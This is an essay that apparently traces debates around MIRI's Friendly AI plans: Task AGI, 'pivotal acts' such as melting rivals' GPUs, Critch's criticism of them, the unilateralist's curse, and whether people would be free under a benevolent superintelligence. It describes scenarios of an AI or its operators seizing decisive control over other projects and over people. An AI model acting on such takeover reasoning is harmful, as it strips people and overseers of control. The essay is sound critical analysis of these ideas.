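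Repeating the review could bring the team to any level of confidence only if each review made its mistakes independently. In that case, a second review that passed 20 per cent of the remaining flawed designs would leave only 36 of the 180, and a third would leave about 7. Suppose instead that 90 of the 180 slipped through because somebody was careless, and the other 90 because they rest on a philosophical error that everyone on the team shares. More reviews will eventually catch the careless mistakes, but they will pass the other 90 every time because the reviewers agree with the error. However often the team checks, its confidence should never rise above 100 divided by 190, or about 0.53. The team also cannot calculate its own limit, since it would have to count errors that it does not recognise as errors. Karnofsky's hundred experts would be in the same position if they had all learned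 the subject from the same few people.

The dispute was therefore about whether the institute's people had blind spots of this kind, and how bad they were. Yudkowsky thought he had reason to be confident. He expected the true answers to hard philosophical questions to fit on a page or less once somebody had cleared up the confusion. He did not regard philosophers' long record of failure as evidence about himself, because they seemed to him "entirely different sorts of creatures". He made an exception for Gary Drescher, who had independently reached the same solution to the problem of free will as he had. Yudkowsky said he would have been nervous if Drescher had then spent decades failing at the next problem by the same methods.

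Dai pointed out that a short answer can still be hard to find. Whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science, has a yes-or-no answer. He also reminded Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky used to say he had solved metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and what makes them true), and that Dai had written several posts explaining why the solution did not satisfy him. Dai's fear about the institute's problems was that it would "solve them incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly", not that it would fail to solve them and waste its donors' money.

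A commenter raised a better objection to Dai's use of history. When philosophers solve a problem, it stops being called philosophy, as happened with much of physics, so the problems still called philosophy are the unsolved ones. Dai accepted that this happens. But the problems that left philosophy were ones where people could check a proposed answer by experiment or mathematical proof, and he did not think the problems in Friendly AI were like that. I find this convincing, but it depends on Friendly AI really needing those problems solved.

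Paul Christiano, a researcher in the discussion who disagreed with Yudkowsky on many points, argued that nobody has to settle metaethics first. People could aim for machines that pursue what their owners would have wanted after thinking for longer, or that leave the owners in control and able to make further choices. He argued that there are usually many ways to reach a goal, and that they are unlikely to all require the same impossible step. Dai asked what "remain in control" means when a powerful AI inevitably influences which options people see and which they choose. Dai also expected careful builders to fall behind, because each new kind of AI would need new safety work, and people with less patience, or with values that are simpler to program, would deploy it before that work was finished.

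One remedy for shared blind spots is to let outsiders look for errors, as cryptographers do. Dai asked why people at MIRI, as the institute was by then called, so often didn't answer his criticisms of their strategy. Muehlhauser replied that explaining strategy takes an enormous amount of time, and gave the example of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who would end up spending about two and a half years on a book that covered perhaps a tenth of the basics. Dai answered that he already shared most of MIRI's assumptions, and that he could not see whose criticisms would be worth a reply if his were not.

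MIRI's supporters could still say that nobody was about to launch anything. Dai himself made this defence in *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane*, arguing that it was too early to give up because further investigation might show that building a Friendly AI is a good idea, even if it looks like a bad one now. But MIRI still aimed to build a Friendly AI. A reply on its behalf in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* defined success as "actually constructing an FAI" and argued that MIRI should start early because nobody else appeared to be doing the work.

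Dai thought the investigation itself carried a risk, because MIRI's mathematics might help other people build AI sooner and leave less time for the routes he preferred, such as raising human intelligence first. One reader doubted this, because research on keeping an AI's goals stable seemed to have little to do with making it more capable. As a rough test, Christiano said he would tentatively favour a project that brought serious safety work forward twice as much as it brought forward AI itself. He had previously accepted a ratio of 1.1, but a very short conversation with Shulman persuaded him to ask for more.

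## From a benevolent ruler to limited systems (2014 to 2022)

Karnofsky and Dai criticised the idea of a sovereign AI. Over the next few years, the people who had wanted to build one began to discuss a more modest goal, an AI that would do one important job when told to and then stop. This looked easier to build safely, but it meant that someone would give the AI its orders.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

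The book that Muehlhauser had mentioned to Dai, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, came out in 2014. It sorts possible machines by how much they leave to the people in charge. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad goals in the world, perhaps for a very long time.

Suppose an oracle, a genie and a sovereign could each help end malaria. When asked how to do it, the oracle describes a plan, and health ministries decide whether to use it. The genie's operators order it to end malaria, and it chooses a method, carries it out and stops. The sovereign's makers gave it a broad goal before they switched it on, and it decides without further orders whether malaria matters more than other problems.

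*Superintelligence 15*, a post for an online reading group on the book, said that goal-directedness and oversight are broadly substitutes, since the more people direct a machine, the less it needs to direct itself. It also noted that the term "sovereign" sounds grander than it is, because quite mundane AIs would fit the definition.

Bostrom thought the line between genies and sovereigns was blurry, since either could show its operators a preview of the likely results before acting. He also thought that an oracle or a genie could give its operators enormous power and would do little to protect anyone from the operators' foolishness. A sovereign is better in this one respect, because nobody needs to give it orders after launch.

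Bostrom's book also proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He thought companies could adopt it without giving up ordinary profits. A firm might promise, for example, to share anything it earned beyond a trillion dollars a year equally with everyone.

The principle rules out a superintelligence that a company or government builds to enrich or empower itself. But it addresses who should benefit much more than who decides what counts as a benefit. A sovereign's makers could honour the principle once, when they choose its goal, whereas a genie's operators would have to honour it with every order.

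### A machine for one job

Sometime between 2014 and 2016, MIRI stopped treating a sovereign as the first thing to build. People who knew the institute have since disagreed about the exact date. Some attributed the change to machine learning advancing faster than MIRI had expected, which left too little time to solve alignment well enough to trust a machine with the whole future.

The replacement was a limited form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle about as wide a range of problems as people can. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an article on a reference website that Yudkowsky helped found, defines a Task AGI as one that follows a series of human orders, each of limited scope. A Task AGI is Bostrom's genie with the added condition that each task must be achievable with a bounded amount of effort and resources.

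The condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose you ask an AI to paint one car pink, and it scores its work by the probability that the car is pink. It can always raise that probability a little by adding another coat, installing a camera or posting a guard, so it never has a reason to stop. A Task AGI would have to treat a pink car as good enough. It would also have to avoid large side effects and recognise when an instruction is ambiguous enough to check with the user.

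If its designers could manage this, a Task AGI would have several advantages over a sovereign. The operators could question and correct it before and during each job. They could limit its capability to what the job required, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. They would also have to describe much less to it. Explaining "cure cancer" so that the machine does not kill the patients is difficult, but probably easier than explaining everything that people value. According to the article, moving to a Task AGI might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

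Yudkowsky still wanted researchers to think about sovereigns first. He feared that anyone who started with a limited system would overlook problems, and he wanted a full list of problems to check each limited design against.

Christiano doubted that the limited machine was the better design. In the comments below the article, he told Yudkowsky that a genie needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision. Those people would soon need advice from other AIs, which would need human decisions of their own, so the human effort required could grow exponentially. He preferred a machine that predicts what its user would say and asks only occasionally. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might find a proposal that would kill the user but that he would approve by mistake. Yudkowsky thought it more than 50 per cent likely that a sovereign is much harder to build than a genie.

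This technical argument also bears on how much human control a Task AGI would preserve. A genie that asks its operators about everything may be too slow to be useful. If it mostly predicts their answers instead, it is faster, but the operators no longer make most of the decisions.

### What counts as pivotal

An AI that only cured cancer would leave every other AI project running, and one of those might still kill everyone. MIRI therefore wanted a task that would change the overall situation. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, people used the term for an action that decisively secures a safe future or makes one far more likely.

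The article compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up, where red aces represent good superintelligences and black aces represent bad ones. An act that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, while one that raised it from 50 to 51 per cent would be very welcome but not pivotal.

By this standard, curing cancer, making a billion dollars and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, are not pivotal. The article's main example is a Task AGI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. In one calendar week, each of them would have about 190 years to work on alignment. Other candidates are a large increase in human intelligence, which need not involve AGI, and preventing anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence. In the "nice case", the prevention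 would be temporary and cause only acceptable collateral damage. A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

The article warns that under a looser definition, people would do safe, familiar research and then argue that it helps indirectly. For example, they might claim that a study of unemployed truck drivers reduces international tension and so prevents an arms race. But the strict definition also pushes people towards drastic plans, because hardly any modest plan meets it.

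*MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) put these ideas in order, working backwards from a good future. It argued that humanity should not rush to decide its long-term future and so needs a stable period in which to think. Before that, somebody must end the "acute risk period" in which AGI might cause a catastrophe at any time. That would probably take new technology, and the most likely way to develop it in time was a "minimal aligned AGI", which its makers had worked very hard to align and given only the abilities needed for the job.

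MIRI expected the builders to be a "strategically adequate" project, with strong security, secrecy about its research, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good and enough of a lead to spend time on safety. It did not believe that any existing project met all these conditions. It promised to say more about them, but when a reader later asked about this, Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that staff had repeatedly failed to write up their thoughts in a form they were comfortable publishing. He explained "a commitment to the common good" as caring about both the present and the very long term, with enough moral humility not to act on every idea that sounds good. This sensibly describes a person one might trust with such a machine, but outsiders cannot use it to tell who fits the description.

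### Whether MIRI meant to do it itself

In 2025 Dai reopened the argument on LessWrong and described MIRI's plan as building a Friendly AI to take over the world in order to reduce the risk of extinction. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and he remembered the plan as making technical progress on alignment, building a public field of research and helping important decision-makers think more clearly.

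Evidence from the early years strongly supports Dai. In a video that was online by 2011, Yudkowsky described his job as solving the theory of Friendly AI and then building the machine. He summed up the institute's reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." In 2013 Muehlhauser reported that he and Yudkowsky had compromised on the wording of MIRI's purposes. These now included implementing a smarter-than-human intelligence "as necessary", though Muehlhauser hoped it would not be necessary.

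The later years are harder to judge. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued that the talk of Task AGI and pivotal acts amounted at least to advising others to think seriously about taking over the world with aligned AI. She remembered people at MIRI discussing acts such as melting all the GPUs, the chips that run AI systems. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, someone told her that this was far too small. She also recalled that in arguments with Christiano, MIRI's researchers expected the first AGI to be so far ahead that it would beat the competition even if it were deliberately limited and inefficient. A project with such a lead would hold enormous power even if its members had no wish to rule.

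Habryka answered that uploading researchers or preventing hostile superintelligences doesn't sound much like taking over the world. He saw a huge moral difference between trying to seize power and telling a project, ideally a legitimate one, how to use the AGI it will build anyway. Bensinger had drawn a similar line years earlier, when some readers took the 2017 sequence for MIRI's own plan. He told them that the sequence described how a good outcome was most likely to happen, and that MIRI was not trying to develop AGI.

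Taylor and Habryka disagreed less than they seemed to. She said it was unclear how far MIRI meant to act itself, and he could not rule out that it did, partly because he knew much less about the four or five years in which MIRI kept most of its research confidential. Dai agreed with Taylor that a more limited version of the plan had survived, but guessed that people at MIRI had different intentions and that Yudkowsky was the most eager to be personally involved. The public evidence therefore suggests that MIRI planned to act directly until about 2013 and mostly advised others after that. It doesn't show what MIRI would have done if its confidential research had worked.

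Part of the quarrel was over the phrase "taking over the world." Preventing every hostile superintelligence requires power over every laboratory and government that might build one, including those that object. The phrase is an exaggeration if the power is brief and narrow, but less of one if the power has to last.

### Critch's case against the intention

By 2022 some people in this circle were saying that whoever built AGI first should use it to stop everyone else. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, had met at least a dozen who meant it, and others who joked about melting the chip factories in a way that was hard to tell from meaning it. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, set out their argument like this:

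1. AGI could cause human extinction if its makers do not align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

Critch accepted the premises, except that he wanted to replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". This change exposes the gap in the argument, because if the world is responsible for stopping dangerous projects, the group doesn't have to do it alone. Long before the group has an AGI, it will probably have other surprising systems, which it can show to influential outsiders who didn't believe they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

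He also thought the intention would do harm long before anyone acted on it. A team that plans to sabotage its neighbours needs recruits who will tolerate hostility to the rest of the world, and other institutions won't want to work with it. As the team grows, its members will suspect newcomers of disloyalty. If the team ever gets a powerful machine, it will feel pressure to use it before rivals can defend themselves. News of the plan will leak as staff change jobs. Competing companies will then fear for their property and even their physical safety, and will race harder and take more risks.

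Critch objected to AGI companies preparing to use force, not to force itself. He thought humanity should develop ways of disabling computer hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI leaking onto the internet or a country developing one recklessly. One example was non-nuclear devices that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. He noted with relief that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold the view he was attacking.

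One reader replied that realistic plans need both technical and political ability, and that a shortage of one increases the need for the other. At the extremes, somebody who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and somebody with unlimited political power would need no AGI. The reader added that a shock may change politicians' priorities but does not make them wiser, so it helps those who have already prepared a plan and met the right officials. Critch liked this framing. In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argued that many people and institutions could turn the world onto a safer path through many separate acts. This would take more coordination than one big act, but less extreme risk.

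Yudkowsky believed that there would be too little time for such a process. He expected that too many groups would have dangerous AGI code three months to two years after the first group did. He argued that if an act within ordinary human power could prevent the disaster, people could do it now, but he knew of no such act. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* took him to mean that even Critch's gentler examples included a step far outside what the public would currently accept.

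Others attacked the term "pivotal act" itself. In a discussion titled *Pivotal acts means something specific*, a critic complained that the term nudges people towards heroic actions, which are mostly not how people make complex systems safer. A defender replied that this rule of thumb may be reliable in general but doesn't help anyone recognize an exception. Another objected that people should not shun the concept, even if they prefer a process to an act. This comes close to distinguishing an argument from a taboo. Critch was making an argument, since he explained which harms he expected and accepted a version of the same capability in other hands.

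His argument is strongest on the effects of intending to build a benevolent superintelligence, because those depend on how rivals react and not on whether AGI can ever be made safe. His argument for the alternative is weaker, because showing officials a frightening system gives them a reason to act but doesn't guarantee that they will, or that they will act within Yudkowsky's three months.

### Ten groups and one mistake

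Another reason to distrust a lone group that decides to save the world applies even if all its members are intelligent and kind. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered situations in which any one of several well-meaning groups can take a step that affects everybody. The step goes ahead if even one group thinks it is good, so the most optimistic group decides for all of them.

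If each of *N* groups independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten groups and a 10 per cent chance of error each, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one acts is about 65 per cent.

Selfishness plays no part in this. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium atoms might start an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether his decision to share the idea had been a mistake. They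 were surer that Thomas Austin had made one when he released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking a few could do little harm.

Their remedy was a "principle of conformity", which groups can follow by pooling their evidence, deferring to a collective decision, or demanding stronger evidence before acting alone. In one of their models, a project's true value and each group's error in estimating it are both spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A single group should act whenever its estimate of the value is above zero. With two groups, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, about 1.

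A team considering a pivotal act should ask why nobody else has done it. If nine other groups could have acted and chose not to, their restraint is evidence that the team has misjudged something. That reasoning fails if the groups share a blind spot, as Dai feared MIRI's people did. If they all made the same mistake together, the chance that somebody acts would fall from 65 per cent to 10 per cent in this example, but the other groups' agreement would no longer be reassuring.

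Defenders of pivotal acts can use the same arithmetic to support their case. Suppose the harmful act is switching on an unsafe AGI, and each of ten groups has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly believing its machine is safe. The chance that at least one group does so is again 65 per cent, and the most direct way to reduce it is to reduce the number of groups, which a pivotal act would do. The curse also applies to vetoes, so Critch's slower process would have to deal with the risk that one mistaken refusal blocks a good treaty when everyone's consent is needed.

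*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* pointed to a concession in the paper it criticizes, that history does not clearly support conformity. Independent people have done a great deal of good without asking permission. But most of them could correct their mistakes, or at least their mistakes did not put everyone at risk. Trial and error is a poor method for an act meant to settle the future for a billion years.

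### Power in the operators' hands

A Task AGI removes one objection to a Friendly Singularity, because no machine would rule over people permanently on its own judgement. If the plan worked, it would also leave the biggest decisions for a calmer period, when many more people might take part. The operators could also notice a mistake and stop, which the makers of a sovereign might never get the chance to do.

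However, the objection to a small group acting for everyone becomes stronger. Arbital's article on Task AGI calls moral hazard the obvious disadvantage of this approach. The makers of a sovereign face temptation mainly while they are building it, when they may not yet have any special power, but the operators of a Task AGI face it for as long as they use the system. Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* raises the possibility of them declaring themselves "God-Emperors", and gives this danger as one reason to want a sovereign eventually, perhaps one directed by CEV, even if the first AGI has to be simpler.

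The temptation could begin more subtly. Suppose the operators have used their machine to stop a reckless AI project, and then a war threatens to kill millions of people. The machine could prevent the war, and refusing to use it would seem heartless. Then there might be a famine, and later an election that a dangerous party looks likely to win. Each time, using the machine could seem better justified than leaving it idle, and the operators would never have to think of themselves as tyrants.

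Appointing overseers doesn't solve this by itself, because the overseers may be tempted too. Arbital suggests requiring both the programmers and the overseers to agree to every task. This is a safeguard only if neither side can act alone in practice. For example, the programmers' veto would last only a month if the overseers could rebuild the machine in that time to obey only them. The arrangement also protects the public only to the extent that the public has some say in choosing one of the two sides.

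Dai raised a different difficulty in 2025. He argued that burning all the GPUs would not end the danger, because the race would restart the next day with everyone building new ones. (He added that Yudkowsky really had a different task in mind, which Dai was unsure he was free to reveal but suspected had similar problems.) If Dai is right, the operators would have to keep finding and stopping new projects for years, and would become a permanent police force with nobody above them.

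The move to limited systems therefore addressed the fear of a machine that rules, and mostly shifted the power to the people who operate it. Hibbard's complaint applies more strongly to limited systems than to CEV, because a Task AGI is designed to do what it is told, whereas a sovereign that really followed humanity's wishes would ignore an owner who ordered it to maximise profits.

### The research push fails

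None of this was tested, because MIRI could not find a way to build the machine. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the confidential research MIRI had started in 2017 had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. This was the research he had been most excited about. It sought new foundations for an AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method by which today's systems learn through many small adjustments that reduce their errors. Some of MIRI's older mathematical research continued. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) quoted the same verdict, and by then MIRI had turned to campaigning for an international halt.

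Habryka thought this reflected well on MIRI, which had stopped just as Shulman had predicted a careful team would. Dai thought it was mostly luck. He argued that Yudkowsky's ideas had fallen so far short that nobody was tempted to use them, and that if they had almost worked, MIRI itself might well have destroyed the world. The episode shows that MIRI could give up a project after years of work, but it is little evidence about the danger Dai feared in 2013, which was a flawed design that looks sound to everyone on the team.

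In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he was no longer asking for proofs of alignment, or for a machine that shared exact human values. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some pivotal feat of engineering with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not think anyone was on course to build even that.

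## Whether people would be free under a benevolent superintelligence (2023)

Most of the objections so far have been that the builders of a superintelligence might get its goals wrong, or that the people who give it orders might become tyrants. In 2023 two writers assumed that the plan would succeed and that the machine would be as kind as its makers hoped, and they still objected. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, argued that people would still not be free. Miya Perry, a psychology researcher and executive coach, argued that a benevolent machine would take over decisions that people need to make for themselves.

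### The kind slaveholder

On the most common view of political freedom, you are free to the extent that nobody interferes with your choices. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, think this leaves out something important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains why with the example of slaves who have a well-meaning master. The law lets him whip them whenever he likes, but he mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is the absence of interference, these slaves have a good deal of it, and more than the slaves of a cruel master. A slave would even become freer as he got better at reading his master's moods and staying on his good side. Republicans find these conclusions absurd, because the master can still do what he likes with the slave, however comfortable the slave has made his life.

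Republicans call this condition domination. They define freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has unchecked power over you, even if they use it kindly. Philip Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) equates freedom with not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other". On this view, you can make the slaves freer only by reducing the master's power or their dependence on him, not by improving his character.

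It is also possible to interfere with someone without dominating them. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them without 24 hours' notice. When Bob refuses her a drink, he interferes with her choice, but on her instructions. Republicans think a government can interfere with its citizens in roughly the same way, provided that the citizens control it.

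### Well-kept pets

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if computers ever got control, people would survive at their sufferance, and that "if we're lucky" the machines might keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, used Pettit's theory to explain what would be wrong with this outcome even if the machines were good owners. His argument runs roughly like this:

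1. People are free only if nobody can interfere in their choices at will, without a check that they control.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices at will, and they would have no means of stopping it.
3. A friendly superintelligence would use this power kindly, but its kindness would not take the power away.
4. So people would be unfree under a friendly superintelligence, just as a pet is unfree when a kind owner gives it the run of the house.
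5. Freedom matters a great deal, so people have strong reason to halt research that might lead to a superintelligence, friendly or not.

Sparrow took the second premise from the people he was criticizing. He called it "an article of faith" in their writings that a superintelligence could defeat human attempts to limit it, and he admitted struggling to form an opinion on whether such a machine was likely. His argument therefore applies to anyone who thinks a superintelligence would be too powerful to restrain and still wants to build a friendly one, which fairly describes Yudkowsky between 2001 and 2004. The argument is less of a problem for people who expect to keep the machine under control, but they face a different problem. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that when an aligned AI coerces people, the main coercer is whoever set its constraints.

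Sparrow considered several safeguards. One was that the machine would interfere only when this was in people's interests, but he replied that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Another was that it would ask people what they wanted and then carry out their decisions, like a civil service. He saw some merit in this idea, but he thought governments ultimately stay honest because their citizens can overthrow them. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, so it would keep consulting them only as long as it wanted to.

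Sparrow admitted that republican intuitions are pushed to their limits if the makers of a superintelligence can guarantee that it will never want to harm anyone. He still thought people would be unfree, because the machine could harm them if it wanted to. In his view, people would be free only if the machine were incapable of wanting to act against humanity's interests. He doubted that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, or that a machine with them would count as a genuine agent. He also feared that the limits would fix one idea of human interests in place while people's own idea of their interests changed.

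The doubt about agency is weak. Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, a reply in the same journal, observed that most people are incapable of wanting to torture an innocent child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops them from being agents. The fear of fixing people's interests in place is stronger, and it exposes a disagreement among republicans about what counts as a check. Some think power is acceptable if it is reliably controlled by effective rules that everybody knows about. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, require the people affected to control it themselves. A machine with permanent, public limits might pass the first test but would fail the second unless people could change the limits, and then whoever could change them would have power over everyone else.

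Sparrow also used what Pettit calls the "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. He expected people to fail this test with a superintelligence and end up pandering to it, as dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them. Pettit's seminar draft *Domination and Subordination* (2026) makes the test a little easier to pass. Pettit thinks people can meet as equals without complete legal protection, because social norms and the fear of losing others' esteem may be enough to restrain the rich. But these restraints work because rich people care what their neighbours think of them and may need their help. A superintelligence might not care what people think of it or need their help.

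Sparrow raised the possibility of making work on AI as universally condemned as work on chemical weapons, which would be a taboo in the full sense. But he gave reasons for it, and he allowed that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he thought the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed".

### Limits, exits and retirement

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers a much more modest arrangement than Sparrow did. A constitution would give a superintelligence authority over a single field, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. Human institutions would keep all their other powers. They could suspend or dissolve the machine's role, and would have to renew its mandate at regular intervals. Even assuming that the machine honestly tries to do its job, the paper finds that the arrangement fails the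 test of non-domination, because a formal right to override the machine gives people little control if they can't use it in practice. Legislators can control an independent central bank because they can see whether inflation is on target, question the people in charge and replace them. They have to be able to tell when the bank is failing, even if its staff are better economists than they are.

The machine's authority could grow without anyone doing anything wrong. Legislatures that saw it do its first job well might vote to give it a second, and then a third. In a pandemic it might exceed its mandate, and people might approve afterwards because it had saved lives.

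One objection is that the paper's method guarantees this result. In Pettit's theory, freedom depends on whether people can contest the decisions of those who govern them, and by definition people can't match a superintelligence. The paper replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligence could pass them. More convincingly, the paper also grants that Pettit's theory assumes rulers and subjects have roughly similar abilities, and that nobody has yet worked out what control would mean without that assumption.

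A right to leave might help. The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the deeper wrong is being set beneath another person, and, in Pettit's account of his view, an unequal relationship is less objectionable when people can easily escape it. People who disliked the machine could perhaps settle in a region it had agreed not to govern. However, the machine could still choose to govern them, as a distant empire could with a colony it had neglected. Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that if the people of England could make the American colonists pay one penny, they could make them pay their last. Leaving would satisfy Sparrow only if people could get beyond the machine's reach, and there might be nowhere habitable that far away.

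Alternatively, the machine could prevent a disaster and then give up its power, as Roman dictators were supposed to. In 458 BC Cincinnatus became dictator during a military crisis, dealt with it in sixteen days and resigned immediately, although the law allowed him six months. But the Romans expected a dictator to step down and could punish him if he didn't, whereas a superintelligence would step down only if it chose to.

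A machine that stepped down but could come back would still dominate people, as a kind master does while he is away. If it destroyed itself, people would be free of its domination but unprotected from the next machine. Even so, this would be a large improvement by republican standards, because republicans treat freedom as a matter of degree, and a month under a machine's power is a much smaller loss of freedom than a permanent one.

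Having several superintelligences that restrain one another may be a more promising safeguard. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* mentions this idea but does not analyse it. Pettit distinguishes between an agent that can interfere with you now and one that might arise later. Both are worth worrying about in proportion to how likely the interference is, but only the first dominates you. If each machine would stop the others from acting against people, and no group of them had joined forces, on Pettit's account none of them would dominate anyone. But he thinks a group dominates you once its members know that they would back one another. He imagines you walking into a café full of hostile racists, each of whom knows that the rest would support him if he told you to get out. Machines that understood one another well might quickly come to know that they would back one another,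 and people might never find out.

### Whether domination is always bad

Luck was willing to accept that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but he questioned whether this would be so bad. He pointed out that Sparrow's reasons apply equally to God. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices, nobody could overthrow him, and nobody could look him in the eye as an equal. So if Sparrow is right, people should hope that God does not exist. Luck thought this would trouble anyone who wants God to exist, including people who don't believe he does.

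Luck's other argument does not depend on religion. He imagined a future in which a friendly superintelligence gives people technologies that transform them, and they grow decadent and fearful. To protect their luxury, they decide to attack every civilisation in the galaxy that might one day threaten them. If the machine can act against human interests, it stops them; otherwise, they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. Luck thought the future in which the machine stops them was clearly better, even though it dominates humanity. He concluded that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have while leaving room for a dominator that interferes only when this is right. He compared this to parenting, in which parents need some unchecked power over their children to look after them properly.

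This shows that freedom isn't the only thing that matters, which Sparrow had more or less conceded. But it doesn't help people tell whether they have the right kind of master. The people in Luck's story presumably believe they are defending themselves, and a tyrannical machine that stopped them from resisting it would look much the same to them. Children can eventually judge how their parents used their power, and other adults can step in if the parents abuse it. Luck himself was not very confident that a friendly superintelligence would deserve to dominate anyone.

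Sparrow's own theory suggests a stronger reply. Domination is already widespread. Dictators dominate their subjects, and an employer who can fire people for their political opinions dominates them even if he never does it. A friendly superintelligence might end all of this and leave people with one master instead of many. Republicans support the state partly because it protects citizens from one another, but they insist that the citizens must control it, a condition the superintelligence would fail because nobody would control it. Still, someone living under a brutal dictator might reasonably doubt that the change would make him less free, and Sparrow's argument does not provide a way to compare the two situations.

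### Perry's case for human agency

Perry (2023) argued in *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, an essay in Palladium Magazine, that the whole project misunderstood human values. She was less interested in how much power the machine would have. What people call their values, she argued, are late products of experience, culture, social strategy and "not a little trauma", and they appear differently in different surroundings. Anyone who claims to understand their own values completely will be surprised by what they do in a sufficiently new environment. Language also captures only part of what people can think, so no description of human values could be complete. Perry didn't see this as a problem, because people manage perfectly well without full self-knowledge and can keep learning more about themselves.

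She compared many of the people pursuing AI to a traumatized person who unknowingly pursues an abusive relationship because bad experiences have deformed their idea of love. This person would say they valued feeling safe and loved, and being "protected by something smarter or stronger than them". An AI that helped them pursue those values as they understood them would harm them. But an AI that looked past what they said would be deciding what was good for them, which creates a difficulty for Perry. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI for human flourishing, raises the same problem of when an AI may resist what a person says they want for the sake of their long-term good, and who has the standing to define that good.

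Perry traced the wish for a final answer about human values to a fear that people are too stupid, evil or insane to decide their own future. She thought everyone should be wary of a rescue that starts from that belief. This is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. She writes in her own essay that people live on autopilot far more than they realise. She differs from the builders of Friendly AI mainly in thinking that people can become better at choosing.

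Her third objection was that handing decisions to machines shrinks human agency, whether or not anybody intends it. She described waiting behind a self-driving car that was too cautious to turn right on a red light, and asking ChatGPT about history and getting a lecture. Both are examples of machines doing a job badly, which a superintelligence presumably would not do. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) gives an example that supports her objection better. It describes people becoming "happy slaves" who let a very capable AI choose their dinner, their partner, their job and their vote, because choosing is tiring. The AI never forces anyone to do anything. Even if it were entirely friendly and had only the power people willingly gave it, they would still lose the habit of running their own lives.

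### Whether CEV assumes fixed values

Perry didn't mention CEV, Yudkowsky's proposal that the AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Much of her criticism does not apply to CEV, which doesn't require anyone to state their values. The AI would study people instead of following a list, and Yudkowsky distrusted lists for much the same reason as Perry. In proposing CEV, he also expected values to change as people learn and reflect.

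However, CEV does assume that there are facts about what people would want under better conditions. Suppose the AI models two futures for a young man called Tom. In one he spends ten years in a monastery, and in the other he spends ten years exploring. Both Toms end up wiser and better informed, but the first wants humanity to live quietly on one planet and the second wants it to fill the galaxy. If Perry is right about how values form, neither of them is the real Tom. Yudkowsky's answer was that the AI should hold back when a person's wishes are unpredictable in this way. But if most people are like Tom on most subjects, the AI will hold back almost everywhere. It might still prevent human extinction, which both Toms would hate. So if Perry's claim about values is true, CEV could do much less, but it would still be coherent.

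Her point about growth is harder to answer. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to let people grow up by themselves, but it would first have to predict where that would lead. The AI could predict what Tom would conclude after ten years of reflection without Tom having done any of that reflection.

### Jimmy's diary and its owner

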